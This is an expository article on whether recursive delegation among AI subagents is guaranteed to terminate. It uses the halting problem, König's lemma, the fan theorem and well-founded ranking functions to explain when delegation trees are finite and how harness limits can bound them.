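# Whether recursive delegation to AI subagents is guaranteed to terminate

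## Delegation trees and what it means for them to terminate

In recursive delegation, an AI agent hands part of its task to a second agent, which can hand part of that to a third, and so on. An agent here is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) together with software that runs it in a loop and lets it call tools. It can open a file, run code or search the web, then use the result to produce its next output. A subagent is an agent that another agent, its parent, starts to do part of the parent's task. *Create custom subagents*, from Anthropic's documentation for its coding assistant Claude Code, gives the example of a reviewer subagent that starts one verifier for each problem it finds. Since each new agent may be able to start others, it is not obvious that the process must end.

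The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It executes the model's tool calls, starts subagents and enforces any limits. Within those limits, how far delegation goes depends on the model. In the systems trained in *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), the model determines when to delegate, what subtask to set and whether to run the new agents in sequence or in parallel.

Suppose someone asks an agent to review a small repository of code. The agent gives each of the three files to a subagent. Two of these subagents split their file further, by function, and the third reviews its short file itself:

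```
repository
├── parser.py
│   ├── read_header
│   └── read_body
├── network.py
│   ├── connect
│   ├── send
│   └── close
└── config.py
```

These nine agents form a delegation tree. Its root is the first agent, and each agent's children are the subagents it starts. An agent's depth is the number of delegations between the root and that agent, so the reviewer of `send` is at depth 2. A chain is a sequence of agents in which each is a child of the one before, such as the agents for the repository, `network.py` and `send`. An agent's branching is the number of children it starts over its whole run, whether or not they run at the same time. The branching is three for the root, two for the `parser.py` agent and zero for the `config.py` agent. An agent's own run is the sequence of model calls and tool calls it makes, excluding those made by its subagents.

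### How delegation can fail to end

The review ends because a repository has finitely many files, a file has finitely many functions, and no agent splits a function. Without facts of this kind, delegation can go on for ever in four ways:

- one agent's own run never stops;
- a chain goes down for ever, each agent starting another below it;
- one agent goes on starting children for ever;
- agents wait for one another, so that no reply ever comes.

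These overlap. An agent that starts children forever must also have an endless own run, because starting children takes a tool call and each call can name only finitely many. The reverse does not hold, since an agent can call its model forever even if it is the only agent in the tree. A chain can be endless even if every own run in it is short.

The risk that an agent's own run never ends is a practical concern. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 agent projects with a tool that reads source code without running it, and confirmed by hand 68 loops with no effective limit in 47 of the projects. In 17 of these loops, the program retries after a failure without a cap. In 16, the agent can keep calling tools, and 5 involve delegation or similar feedback between agents. One assistant published by NVIDIA calls its model again with a corrective message whenever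 the output is empty, with no limit on the number of attempts.

Some of these loops end when the model's output no longer requests a tool. Hou and colleagues rightly do not count this as a bound, because the model will usually stop requesting tools but is not guaranteed to. Their figures cover loops that could run forever, and they did not observe any that did.

### Finite, bounded in advance, and done

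Different claims about whether a delegation tree terminates are easily confused. The weakest is that the tree is finite, meaning that the system eventually stops starting new agents. A stronger claim is that the whole process ends. This follows if the tree is finite, each agent's own run stops, and no agent waits forever.

A stronger claim is that the size of the tree is bounded in advance, meaning that someone can state a maximum number of agents before the run starts. Whoever pays for the run needs this stronger claim. A tree can be finite without such a bound. For example, a root agent might count the files in a shared folder, to which other people are still adding, and then start one subagent per file. None of the subagents delegates, so the tree is finite whatever the count is, but no number chosen beforehand is sure to be large enough.

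Neither claim implies that the task gets done. A harness that refuses every request for a subagent guarantees a tree of one agent, and that agent may fail. When a Claude Code subagent reaches the turn limit its user set, the harness returns its output marked as partial. Liu (2026) draws the same distinction in *$\lambda_A$*, a formal language for describing agents. An agent with a cap of 20 steps and no tool for declaring itself finished uses all 20, which Liu calls "a forced truncation rather than a clean termination".

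An answer from the top-level agent does not prove that every agent below it has stopped. Anthropic notes that, in some configurations of Claude Code, a subagent can keep running after the agent that started it has stopped.

### The agent that passes on its whole task

Unrestricted delegation is not guaranteed to terminate. Suppose an agent responds to any task by starting one subagent with exactly the same task, waiting for its answer and returning that answer. If the root agent does this, so does its child, because it has the same instructions and the same task. The same is true at every depth, so each agent starts another below it and the chain has no last member.

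Each agent in this chain delegates only once, to a single subagent, so nothing would look excessive to someone inspecting any one agent's run. The fault is in how the task an agent passes on relates to the task it received.

*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026), which presents a system for managing agents' memory, describes this hazard as an infinite chain of agents, none of which performs any work. *ReDel* (2024), a toolkit for building recursive agent systems, calls it "undercommitment" when an agent does no work itself and delegates the task it was given. In its tests, some agents kept delegating until they reached a depth limit or ran out of time. Its measure of undercommitment was rough because it counted any chain of three or more agents with at most one child each, and a legitimate three-stage task can also produce such a chain.

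It is unclear how often current models behave this way. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, but their system included a guard against it. If a system's rules permit even one endless chain, the system is not guaranteed to terminate, however rarely such chains occur.

### Why no general test exists

No software can correctly determine, for every agent system, whether the delegation tree is finite, even when given a description of the system that includes its prompts, tools and first task. The reason is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program with a given input ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm answers this question correctly for every program.

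The argument starts from the fact that agents can carry out any program, most simply by using a tool that runs code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that a harness connects to a general computing device. If the agent uses the device to run a program that never halts, no result comes back and the agent is stuck. An agent therefore "inherits the halting problem of the tools it is using".

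Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that for every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, some agent can imitate it without a tool for running code. They define an agent as a loop with a memory. In each pass, one model call determines whether to stop, another computes the next change to the memory, and a simple tool writes that change. Each pass imitates one machine step, and if the machine halts after $t$ steps, the agent checks whether to stop at most $t + 1$ times. The proof requires a memory that can grow without limit.

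Qiao and colleagues construct their models for the purpose, but existing models can also work. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, added an external memory and a fixed set of prompts to the unaltered language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B. The combination can simulate a universal Turing machine, which runs any program that it receives as data. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) achieves the same result without external memory, relying instead on the model's own output, which grows without limit.

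Any Turing machine P and its input can be turned into a delegation tree. Each agent reads the current state of the computation from memory, performs one step and checks whether P has halted. If so, the agent returns the result; otherwise, it starts one subagent to continue from the new state. The delegation tree is then a single chain with one agent for each step P takes, so it is finite exactly when P halts.

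A checker for delegation trees would therefore solve the halting problem, because one could find out whether P halts by mechanically translating P into the corresponding system and running the checker on it. No algorithm solves the halting problem, so no such checker exists. Each agent in this construction does only a small, fixed amount of work and starts at most one child, so even restricting agents this tightly would not make a checker possible.

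There is a more direct argument that no program can correctly predict, for every agent system, whether it will stop. Suppose such a program existed. We could give it to an agent as a tool, along with a full description of the agent itself, and instruct the agent to obtain the prediction and do the opposite. If the program predicts that the agent will stop, the agent delegates for ever; if it predicts that the agent will never stop, the agent stops at once. The prediction is wrong either way. Franco and Gershenson use a construction of this type against programs that are supposed to predict whether an agent is safe.

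The impossibility is one-sided. Running a system that terminates will eventually show that it does, but seeing that a system is still running, even after a year, doesn't show whether it will ever stop.

### Why some systems can still be proved to stop

The theorem rules out a test that is right about every system, but a proof may still be possible for one system, such as the code review, or for a whole class of systems too limited to express every program. The translation from P fails for such a class because the class contains no system that could imitate P.

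In Liu's language, for example, the only loop carries a counter that goes down by one at each pass, and the loop ends when the counter reaches zero. Liu proves that a loop with a cap of $n$ ends within $n$ passes, whether or not the model ever signals that it is finished, and the proof-checking software Coq has verified the proof. With a cap of 20 and a price of one cent per model call, a run therefore costs at most 20 cents.

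That figure assumes that the body of the loop calls itself at most once per pass and that every call to a model or a tool ends. A body that called itself twice could go through $2^n - 1$ passes, more than a million for $n = 20$, although it would still end. The second assumption matters more for delegation, because if a tool starts a subagent, whether the call ends is the question at issue. A cap on steps therefore guarantees that an agent's own run ends only if its subagents finish, so the tree below it needs its own limit. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), in which every subagent has the same power to start others as its parent, limits depth to 3 by default.

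Software engineers have long used specialised analysers to search for a proof that an ordinary program stops, though the search may fail. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested language models on termination problems from SV-COMP, a competition for such analysers. The strongest models predicted whether a program stops almost as well as the analysers, but fell well short when they had to construct a valid formal proof. Their predictions can be useful, but without a proof they don't guarantee that a program stops.

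### The objection that money and hardware are finite

Every real delegation tree is finite. An engineer may well argue that this is because real systems run on finite hardware and somebody pays for every model call, but finite memory is not the reason.

A machine with $M$ bits of memory has at most $2^M$ states. If it is deterministic and receives no outside input, it either halts within $2^M$ steps or returns to an earlier state and loops forever. Whether it halts is therefore decidable in principle, but finite memory doesn't guarantee that it will. Deciding may also be infeasible in practice, since a single kilobyte allows about $10^{2466}$ states. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar result for their question about safety. With bounds on context, values and running time, it becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount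 of memory. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time.

Limits on money and time do force delegation to end. If an account holds $B$ dollars, nobody adds to it, and every model call costs at least $c$ dollars, the system can make at most $B/c$ calls. With 10,000 dollars and a price of one cent per call, that is a million calls. The agent that passes on its whole task could use them all to build a chain of a million agents, each making one call, without any agent reviewing any code.

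Running out of money is not an acceptable bound, because reaching it does damage. Hou and colleagues judge that 65 of their 68 loops could exhaust the budget for model calls, and that 65 could tie up the model service. They also warn of repeated effects outside the system, such as file writes and database updates, which running out of money does not undo. The same reasoning gives a useful bound when someone chooses the limit deliberately. For example, an engineer can have the harness halt everything after 500 model calls, basing the limit on what the task is worth instead of how much money its owner has.

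## König's lemma and the finiteness of delegation trees

A cap on the total number of model calls makes every delegation tree finite, but it can cut off useful work. Without a cap, a tree is still finite if each agent starts only finitely many children and every chain of delegation ends. This follows from König's lemma, which Dénes König published in 1927.

König's lemma states that an infinite tree in which every node has finitely many children contains an infinite path from the root. In a delegation tree, such a path is an endless chain of agents, each delegating to the next.

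König reached the result while looking for a combinatorial proof of the Cantor–Schröder–Bernstein theorem, which states that two sets have the same size if each has the same size as some part of the other. He had been trying to find one since 1914, according to *The Prehistory of the Subsystems of Second-Order Arithmetic* (2016). *König's Infinity Lemma and Beth's Tree Theorem* reports that a version of the lemma already appears in his 1926 paper. By the time he wrote his 1936 textbook, he valued the lemma as a general method for extending results from the finite to the infinite.

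### The proof

A node's descendants are its children, their children and so on. *An Analysis of a Virtually Synchronous Protocol* (2015), which uses the lemma to study the order of events in a distributed system, calls a node "heavy" if it has infinitely many descendants. The proof has three steps:

1. The root of an infinite tree is heavy, because every other node is its descendant.
2. Every heavy node has a heavy child. Suppose a node has $k$ children, and these have only finitely many descendants each, $n_1, \dots, n_k$. The node then has $k + n_1 + \dots + n_k$ descendants, which is a finite number, so it is not heavy.
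3. Start at the root and move to a heavy child, then to a heavy child of that child, and so on. By step 2 there is always a next node, so the path never ends.

Each move must be to a heavy child. If the root of an infinite tree has two children and one of them has no children, a path that moves to that one stops there.

Step 2 requires finite branching. A sum of finitely many finite numbers is finite, but a node with infinitely many children has infinitely many descendants even if none of its children is heavy.

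### What the lemma means for agents

Termination arguments can use the contrapositive of the lemma, which states that a tree is finite if every node has finitely many children and there is no infinite path. Larchey-Wendling notes in *Constructive Substitutes for Kőnig's Lemma* that logicians have used the lemma to prove that algorithms terminate, including one that decides which formulas are valid in a logic of relevant implication.

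Each tool call can start only finitely many subagents, so an agent whose own run ends has finitely many children. By König's lemma, the delegation tree is therefore finite if every agent's own run ends and no chain of delegation is endless.

The tree in this result contains every agent that the system starts during one run. At any moment only finitely many agents have been started, so an infinite tree is one that keeps growing forever. This holds whether the agents work in parallel or one after another.

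The proof requires only that each agent's own run contain finitely many calls, so it isn't circular, even though a parent that waits for a subagent can finish only if the subagent does. A parent stuck waiting makes no further calls and starts no more children, so its waiting can't make the tree infinite. A cap on an agent's calls is therefore enough to make its branching finite, whatever its subagents do.

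If the delegation tree is finite, the whole process terminates, provided that every model call and ordinary tool call returns and that agents wait only for their own children. The agents without children finish first. An agent whose children have all finished has the answers it was waiting for, so it can finish too. Since the tree has finitely many levels, the root agent eventually finishes.

Existing systems limit their own runs in several ways, some more reliable than others. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) studies a loop that writes and criticises successive drafts, and can stop early if the drafts no longer differ much in meaning. Like Liu's, its proof of termination relies on a cap on the number of rounds, so it holds even if an adversary writes the drafts. The paper treats convergence of the drafts as something to measure, and does not claim that they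 must converge.

Liu examined 663 agent configurations from the code-hosting site GitHub and found six mechanisms for ending a run besides an explicit instruction to terminate. They differ in which of the two conditions they help with:

- A cap on iterations, which 86 configurations used, or on rounds of conversation limits an agent's own run.
- A setting that forbids an agent to delegate ends any chain that reaches that agent, but the agent's own run can still go on for ever.
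- A check for a particular phrase in the model's output guarantees neither condition, because the model may never produce the phrase.

The other two mechanisms are end points in a workflow graph and logic in the framework's code. Their guarantees depend on the particular graph or code.

### Why both conditions matter

Delegation can continue forever even if each agent's own run is limited. For example, if every agent passes its whole task to a new subagent, each agent delegates only once, but the chain never ends.

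Suppose a root agent starts a subagent, reads its answer, starts another, and continues like this forever. None of the subagents delegates, so no chain contains more than two agents, but the tree is infinite. A depth limit would not stop this, since the depth never exceeds 1.

A guard against endless chains therefore also needs a limit on branching. Ehrlich and Blackman's guard requires a subagent that delegates further to declare which work it hands over and which it keeps. They exempt an agent that splits its work among parallel subagents, on the grounds that siblings do not create nested chains. That is correct, but the exemption means that something else has to stop an agent from starting siblings for ever, even if the guard prevents every endless chain.

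Of the two conditions, only the absence of endless chains is necessary for the tree to be finite. A finite tree can contain an agent whose own run never ends, as long as each agent creates only finitely many subagents. Requiring every agent's own run to end is a simple way to guarantee this finite branching, and the whole process can't end unless every run does.

### Finite trees without a known bound

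The lemma gives no maximum number of agents and no maximum depth. If someone knows that every agent has at most $b$ children and that no agent is deeper than $d$, the tree has at most

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$$

agents, which for $b = 10$ and $d = 3$ is 1,111. König's lemma assumes only that each agent has some finite number of children and that each chain has some finite length. These numbers may differ from agent to agent and from run to run.

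In many systems, nobody knows the numbers in advance. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) lists several systems that create agents during a run, including AgentSpawn and AOrchestra, which construct agents to suit the task.

A user saves an online discussion as a file and asks an agent to summarise it. The root agent reads the opening post and its direct replies, then starts a subagent for each reply it considers worth following up. Each subagent does the same with its reply. An agent that finds no reply worth following up summarises its own post and returns the summary. The root might find 12 replies and start 5 subagents, one of which starts 9 more, while no other subagent starts any. The tree then has 15 agents, but nobody could have known this from the instructions.

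The delegation tree meets both conditions of König's lemma. Each agent reads a finite list of replies and starts at most one subagent for each, so its own run ends. In a chain of delegation, each agent after the first works on a reply to the previous agent's post. No post can occur twice in a chain, and the file contains finitely many posts, so every chain ends. The tree is therefore finite, whichever replies the agents choose.

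If the file holds 401 posts, there can be at most 401 agents. This bound depends on the file, so it is known only once the user has chosen one. No fixed bound on the number of agents holds for every possible discussion. There is no fixed bound on depth either, because a discussion can be a single thread of any length, with each post replying to the one before.

The result also depends on the file being fixed. If the agents read the live discussion, people can keep posting while the agents work. The last agent in a chain might then always find a new reply to hand to a subagent, so the argument against an endless chain fails.

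### Endless chains that no program can find

By König's lemma, an infinite tree with finite branching has an endless chain, but the lemma gives no method for finding one. The proof moves at each step to a child with infinitely many descendants, and there may be no way to tell which child that is. As Larchey-Wendling notes, no algorithm decides in general whether something is infinite.

*Brouwer's Fan Theorem as an axiom* (Veldman, 2011) gives an example based on the decimal digits of $\pi$ that is easily restated in terms of agents. A root agent starts two subagents, E and O, and each begins a chain. The $n$th agent in either chain computes the first $n$ digits of $\pi$ and looks for the first block of 99 consecutive nines. In E's chain, the agent starts a successor unless it finds that this block ends at an odd-numbered place. In O's chain, it starts a successor unless it finds that the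 block ends at an even-numbered place.

If $\pi$ contains no such block, both chains are infinite. If the first block ends at an even place, E's chain is infinite and O's stops; if it ends at an odd place, the reverse happens. The tree is infinite in every case, and each agent below the root has at most one child. But we have no proof that E's chain is infinite and no proof that O's is, so we can't say which subagent an infinite path should go to first.

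In this example, one of two simple programs describes the endless chain, though we don't know which. But in the early 1950s, the logician Stephen Kleene showed that there is an infinite tree for which no program can list the nodes of any infinite path, even though each node has at most two children and a program can check whether any given node belongs to the tree.

To build one, we number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. The nodes of the tree are finite strings of zeros and ones, and the children of a string are the strings that extend it by one digit. A string of length $n$ belongs to the tree if it passes a test for every $e$ less than $n$. If program $e$ outputs 0 or 1 within $n$ steps when run on input $e$, digit $e$ of the string (counting from zero) must differ from that output.

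This tree has the properties Kleene needed:

- A program can check any string of length $n$, because it only has to run $n$ programs for $n$ steps each.
- The tree is infinite, because for every length one can choose digits that differ from all the outputs seen so far.
- No program computes an infinite path. Suppose program $e$ did, giving digit $k$ of the path for each input $k$. On the input $e$ it would output digit $e$ after some number of steps. Once the strings on the path were long enough for the test to reach that output, digit $e$ would have to differ from itself.

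By König's lemma, the tree still has an infinite path. An exercise in *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) asks the reader to show that such a path can be computed with an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts. If a node has finitely many descendants, a search through successive levels below it will eventually find an empty one. The device can determine whether this search ever stops, and so whether the node is heavy. If each node has finitely many children but there is no computable limit on how many, the exercise calls for a stronger device, which determines whether programs that use the first device halt.

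Kleene's tree can also be a delegation tree. Each agent receives a string, tests its two possible extensions, and starts a subagent for each extension that passes. Each agent finishes its own run and has at most two children, but delegation continues forever.

Suppose an inspector writes a program that follows one chain down this tree, using a fixed rule to choose each subagent. Whatever the rule, the program eventually reaches an agent with no children, since otherwise it would compute an infinite path. The inspector could try any number of such rules and find that every chain they follow ends. Counting the agents at each depth would be more informative, because every depth contains at least one agent. However, the inspector can only count finitely many depths, so the counts can't prove that the tree is infinite.

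### The fan theorem and a bound for every run

König's lemma can be applied to all the runs a system could have, as well as to the agents of a single run. Applied to all possible runs, it does give a bound, although the bound is not easy to find. The relevant version is L. E. J. Brouwer's fan theorem, which he formulated at almost the same time as König's lemma.

A fan is a finitely branching tree in which every path can be continued forever. A bar is a set of nodes that every infinite path meets. By the fan theorem, every bar has a finite subset that is also a bar. If $N$ is the depth of the deepest node in that subset, every infinite path meets the bar within $N$ steps, so the same bound holds for all paths.

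*The Prehistory of the Subsystems of Second-Order Arithmetic* notes that the fan theorem and König's lemma are equivalent in ordinary mathematics. But Brouwer accepted only constructive mathematics, in which a proof that something exists must provide a way to find it. König's lemma fails by this standard, as the example with $\pi$ illustrates. Brouwer defended the fan theorem by arguing, as Veldman explains, that knowledge that a set of nodes is a bar must rest on a proof of a particular step-by-step form.

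The theorem can be applied to agents through the tree of possible histories of the whole system, where a history records the model outputs and tool results so far. If the harness limits the length of every output and every result, each history has only finitely many possible next steps, so this tree is a fan. The bar is the set of histories at which the system has stopped. If every possible run eventually stops, there is a single number $N$ such that every run stops within $N$ steps. Since one step can start only a limited number of agents, the delegation tree also has a maximum size.

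This is consistent with the saved discussion example, where the first step had infinitely many possible outcomes because the user could choose a file of any size. If the harness refuses files larger than one gigabyte, a discussion can have at most a billion posts, since each takes up at least one byte. The system then has a bound, but one too large to be much use in limiting the cost of a run.

In principle, a program can find $N$ by listing the possible histories step by step until none is left unfinished. This search ends if every run stops and otherwise continues forever. It is infeasible in practice, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the units of text it produces) has $10^{5000}$ possible outputs of 1,000 tokens for a single call.

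A system that terminates against every possible automated tester may still run for ever on other input. Suppose a system asks for a 0 or a 1 from outside at each step, and stops as soon as the digits received so far form a string outside Kleene's tree. If a program supplies the digits, the system always stops, because no program can produce an infinite path through the tree. But there is no bound on how long it takes, and some sequence of digits that no program can produce would keep it running for ever. The fan theorem does not apply if one considers only the sequences that programs can compute. *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory* (2020) makes the same point in a setting where all functions are computable, and where Kleene's tree is therefore infinite but has no infinite path.

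Ordinary agent systems are unlikely to resemble this artificial example. Tests usually fall short simply because they cover only a few runs. A proof that covers every chain without examining chains one by one would solve both problems.

Larchey-Wendling describes a suitable form of evidence, which works upwards from the agents that have no children. An agent counts as settled if all its children are settled, so an agent without children is settled automatically, and a parent becomes settled once all its children are. If the root is settled and every agent has finitely many children, the tree is finite, because the number of agents below each settled agent is a finite sum of finite numbers. This argument is acceptable even in constructive mathematics, since it doesn't require determining which child is heavy. For a real system, the difficulty is showing in advance that the root will be settled,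 usually by finding a quantity that falls with every delegation and can't fall forever.

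## Well-founded orderings and chains of delegation

One way to show that no chain of delegation is endless is to give every agent a value and check that each subagent's value is lower than its parent's. This works if the values are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, because a chain that starts at 5, for example, can contain at most five delegations. It doesn't work if negative numbers are also allowed, because the values can then keep falling forever.

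An ordering is well-founded if it has no infinite sequence in which each element is smaller than the one before. A ranking function gives every agent a rank, which is a value in a well-founded ordering, such that each subagent's rank is strictly smaller than its parent's.

If a system has a ranking function $r$, it has no endless chain. Suppose the agents $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ formed one, each being the parent of the next. Their ranks would then satisfy

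$$r(a_0) > r(a_1) > r(a_2) > \dots$$

without end, which is impossible in a well-founded ordering.

Using this result requires proving that the ordering is well-founded, which mathematicians have already done for the common ones, and that the rank falls at every delegation. The second proof only compares parents with their children, so nobody needs to follow whole chains. Each child's rank must be strictly lower than its parent's, because an agent that passes on its whole task could otherwise give its child the same rank.

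If every chain ends, a rank exists, because the relation "is a descendant of" is then a well-founded ordering of the agents, and each agent can serve as its own rank. This does not help in practice, since one must already know that the chains end. No general method can find a useful rank whenever one exists, because such a method would contradict the undecidability of the halting problem.

A model may report its own rank wrongly. But if the harness computes the rank and refuses any delegation that doesn't lower it, no chain can be endless, whatever the models do.

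### Origins in program verification

This method is almost as old as the stored-program computer. In *Checking a large routine*, a talk at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, Turing (1949) asked how one person can check a program that another has written. He proposed that the programmer supply definite statements for the checker to verify one at a time. To show that the program stops, the programmer supplies a quantity "which is asserted to decrease continually and vanish when the machine stops".

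Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, turned this into a general standard of proof. He attaches a function to each point in a program. The function's values lie in a well-ordered set, which is a well-founded ordering in which any two different elements are comparable. Showing that every command lowers the value then proves termination, "a global property of a flowchart, by local arguments". Floyd attributes the underlying ideas to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. For a chain of agents, the proof must show that every delegation lowers the value.

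### Natural numbers and sets of tools

The natural numbers are well-founded because only $n$ of them lie below $n$. A harness can use them directly by giving the root agent the number 3, giving each subagent a lower number than its parent's, and preventing any agent numbered 0 from starting a subagent. This sets a depth limit equal to the root's number.

A rank can be a set instead of a number. Suppose each subagent receives a subset of its parent's tools that leaves out at least one. The set then shrinks at every delegation, so a chain that starts from an agent with five tools contains at most five delegations. One subagent might be able to search the web and read files, while another can read files and run code. Neither set contains the other, so these two agents are not ordered, but the proof still works because it compares only parents with children. *Proving Termination with Multiset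 Orderings* (Dershowitz and Manna, 1978) defines well-founded orderings without requiring every two elements to be comparable.

### Pairs in lexicographic order

Some chains end even though no single number falls at every delegation. Suppose a company is updating an old program to the current release of a programming language, one release at a time. Each agent converts one file and hands the rest of the work to a single subagent. When no files remain for one release, the next agent lists the files that need converting for the following release. This list may be longer than the list for the previous release.

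An agent's rank can be the pair $(a, b)$, where $a$ is the number of releases still to come after the present one and $b$ is the number of files left to convert for the present one. Lexicographic order compares pairs as a dictionary compares words, by looking at the first component and turning to the second only if the first components are equal. A chain might have the ranks

$$(2,2) > (2,1) > (2,0) > (1,40) > (1,39) > \dots$$

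The number of files jumps from 0 to 40, but the pair still falls because the number of releases has fallen.

Pairs of natural numbers are well-founded in this order because no sequence of them can decrease forever. In a decreasing sequence, the first component never increases, and it can decrease only finitely many times. Once it stops decreasing, the second component must decrease at every step, which a natural number cannot do forever.

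This proof gives no maximum length for the chain. Knowing that the root has rank (2, 2) isn't enough to determine how many agents there will be, because nobody has yet counted the files for the next release. The proof also requires that agents can't add files to the release they are working on. If they could, $b$ could rise while $a$ stayed the same, and the chain might never end.

If the second component is capped, each pair $(a, b)$ can be replaced by a single whole number. For example, if no release needs more than 999 files converted, $1000a + b$ falls at every delegation, so a chain that starts at (2, 2) contains at most 2,002 delegations.

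Turing used the same device in 1949. His example was a program that calculates $n!$ by repeated addition, with one loop inside another. As Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, explains, the falling quantity amounts to three numbers in lexicographic order: $n - r$ for the outer loop, $r - s$ for the inner loop, and $k$ for the position in the program. Turing also offered a "less highbrow" version, the integer

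$$2^{80}(n-r) + 2^{40}(r-s) + k.$$

Each time the outer loop advances, the first term falls by $2^{80}$, while the second rises by only $2^{40}$. He pointed out that the programmer could also choose the quantity to give an upper limit on the time until the machine stops.

An ordinary number is therefore the better rank if one is available. Floyd considers other orderings more convenient in some cases and perhaps necessary in a few, but he did not always need the ones he chose. Filliâtre gives computer-checkable versions of Floyd's examples in *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, and calls the lexicographic ordering for the division program "unnecessarily complex". In the language-release example, pairs are necessary if no one can state at the start a limit on the number of files for a later release.

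Lexicographic order also works for triples and longer lists, but only if all the lists have the same length, as Floyd specifies. If the length can vary, dictionary order allows the endless descent

$$(1) > (0,1) > (0,0,1) > (0,0,0,1) > \dots$$

A chain of agents could follow this sequence if each agent were free to add another level to the plan it received.

### Ordinals

Ordinals extend the natural numbers beyond the finite. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes $\omega$, the smallest ordinal greater than every natural number. Then come $\omega + 1$, $\omega + 2$ and so on, followed by $\omega \cdot 2$, $\omega \cdot 2 + 1$ and so on. Every ordinal below $\omega^2$ has the form $\omega \cdot a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are natural numbers, and two such ordinals are compared first by $a$, then by $b$. Every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

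An agent has rank $\omega$ if the chain below it is certain to end but its length depends on something the agent does not yet know. An agent that summarises a saved discussion has rank $\omega$ before it opens the file. Once it has read the file, it can give each subagent a natural number as its rank, equal to the length of the longest series of replies below that subagent's post.

In the language-release example, the agent that starts the work might not know how many releases there are. If so, it has rank $\omega^2$. After looking up the list, it can start a subagent of rank $\omega \cdot 2 + 2$, or $\omega \cdot 7 + 300$, or any other ordinal of this form. Each copy of $\omega$ represents one more time that an agent will find out how much work remains.

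### Integers and fractions

The integers are not well-founded, because they include the endless descent 0, −1, −2, −3 and so on. A small programming mistake can let a harness's delegation counter descend forever in the same way. Suppose the harness subtracts 2 from the counter at each delegation and refuses to delegate only when the counter equals 0. Starting from 5, the counter goes to 3, 1, −1, −3 and so on, so it never equals 0 and the harness never refuses. The harness can prevent this by refusing any delegation that would take the counter below 0.

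The positive fractions are bounded below by 0, but they are not well-founded either. If each agent gives its subagent half its own priority, the priorities along a chain can be 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without end.

Having infinitely many elements below a starting point does not by itself allow an endless descent. Infinitely many pairs lie below (1, 0), namely (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and so on, but the first step down from (1, 0) leads to one of them, say (0, 500), and from there at most 500 further steps are possible. Among the positive fractions, a descent from 1 can continue forever because every step down leaves infinitely many smaller fractions.

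### Smullyan's ball game

A ranking function rules out endless chains, but a delegation tree also branches, so the number of outstanding tasks can grow enormously. A game that the logician Raymond Smullyan published in 1979 shows why the process can still end despite this growth.

Math-Frolic's *Everybody Loves Raymond* (2019), a blog post, retells it with ping-pong balls. Each ball has a positive whole number on it, and there is an unlimited supply of balls with each number. A box starts with finitely many balls. On each move, the player takes out one ball and puts in any finite number of balls with lower numbers. Nothing can replace a ball numbered 1, because no ball has a lower number. The question is whether the player can keep the game going forever.

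*The Emptier-Filler Game* (2022), a university course sheet, presents ball replacement as a contest between two players, one who takes balls out and one who puts replacements in. In one example, the second player replaces a single ball numbered 1,000 with 999,999,999 balls numbered 999 and 888,876,234,012 balls numbered 8.

To apply the game to delegation, let each ball be a task that no agent has yet taken up, and let its number be the task's rank. When an agent takes up a task, the ball leaves the box, and the subtasks the agent hands to its subagents go in. Suppose, for example, that a publisher wants agents to check the references in a short book. Checking the book has rank 3, checking a chapter has rank 2, and checking one reference has rank 1. The book has two chapters, one with three references and the other with two. One possible game is:

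| Move | Ball taken out | Balls put in | Box afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | none | 2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 5 to 8 | 1 each time | none | empty |

The game lasts eight moves, one for each of the eight agents. Neither the number of balls nor their sum falls at every move. The number goes from 1 to 2, 4, 3 and 4 before falling steadily to 0, and the sum rises from 3 to 5 before it falls.

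The game always ends, whatever the player does. *From a ball game to incompleteness* presents this as an application of a result about trees, and it can be proved with König's lemma. In the tree, each ball is a child of the ball it replaced, and an extra root sits above the balls that were in the box at the start. Every ball has finitely many children, and every path is finite because the numbers fall along it, so by König's lemma the tree is finite. Each move uses up one ball of the tree, so there are finitely many moves.

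Math-Frolic (2011) sketches a second proof that does not use trees. If the box contains only balls numbered 1, each move removes a ball and the game ends. Suppose that every game with numbers up to $k$ ends, and consider a game whose highest number is $k + 1$. No move can add a ball numbered $k + 1$, so the player can remove such balls only finitely many times. After the last such removal, all moves involve only balls numbered $k$ or lower. These moves form a game with numbers up to $k$, which ends by assumption.

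Each move must replace a ball with a finite number of others, but that number has no fixed limit, just as a node in König's lemma can have any finite number of children. Even a game that starts with a single ball numbered 2 can therefore last longer than any number of moves stated in advance.

### Ranking all outstanding tasks together

Dershowitz and Manna found an ordering in which every move makes the contents of the box, taken as a whole, smaller. *A Geometrical Approach to Multiset Orderings* credits them with what seems to be the first use of multiset orderings to prove that programs terminate. A multiset is a collection in which the same element can occur more than once, such as the balls 2, 1, 1 and 1. In their ordering, a multiset becomes smaller when one or more elements are removed and any finite number are added, each smaller than some removed element.

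In symbols, $M$ is greater than $M'$ if there are finite multisets $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, with $X$ not empty, such that

$$M = X \cup Z, \qquad M' = Y \cup Z,$$

and every element of $Y$ is smaller than some element of $X$. Here $Z$ is the part that stays the same. For example, $\{3, 3, 4, 0\}$ is greater than $\{3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2\}$, because one can take out the 4 and the 0 and put in two 3s and two 2s.

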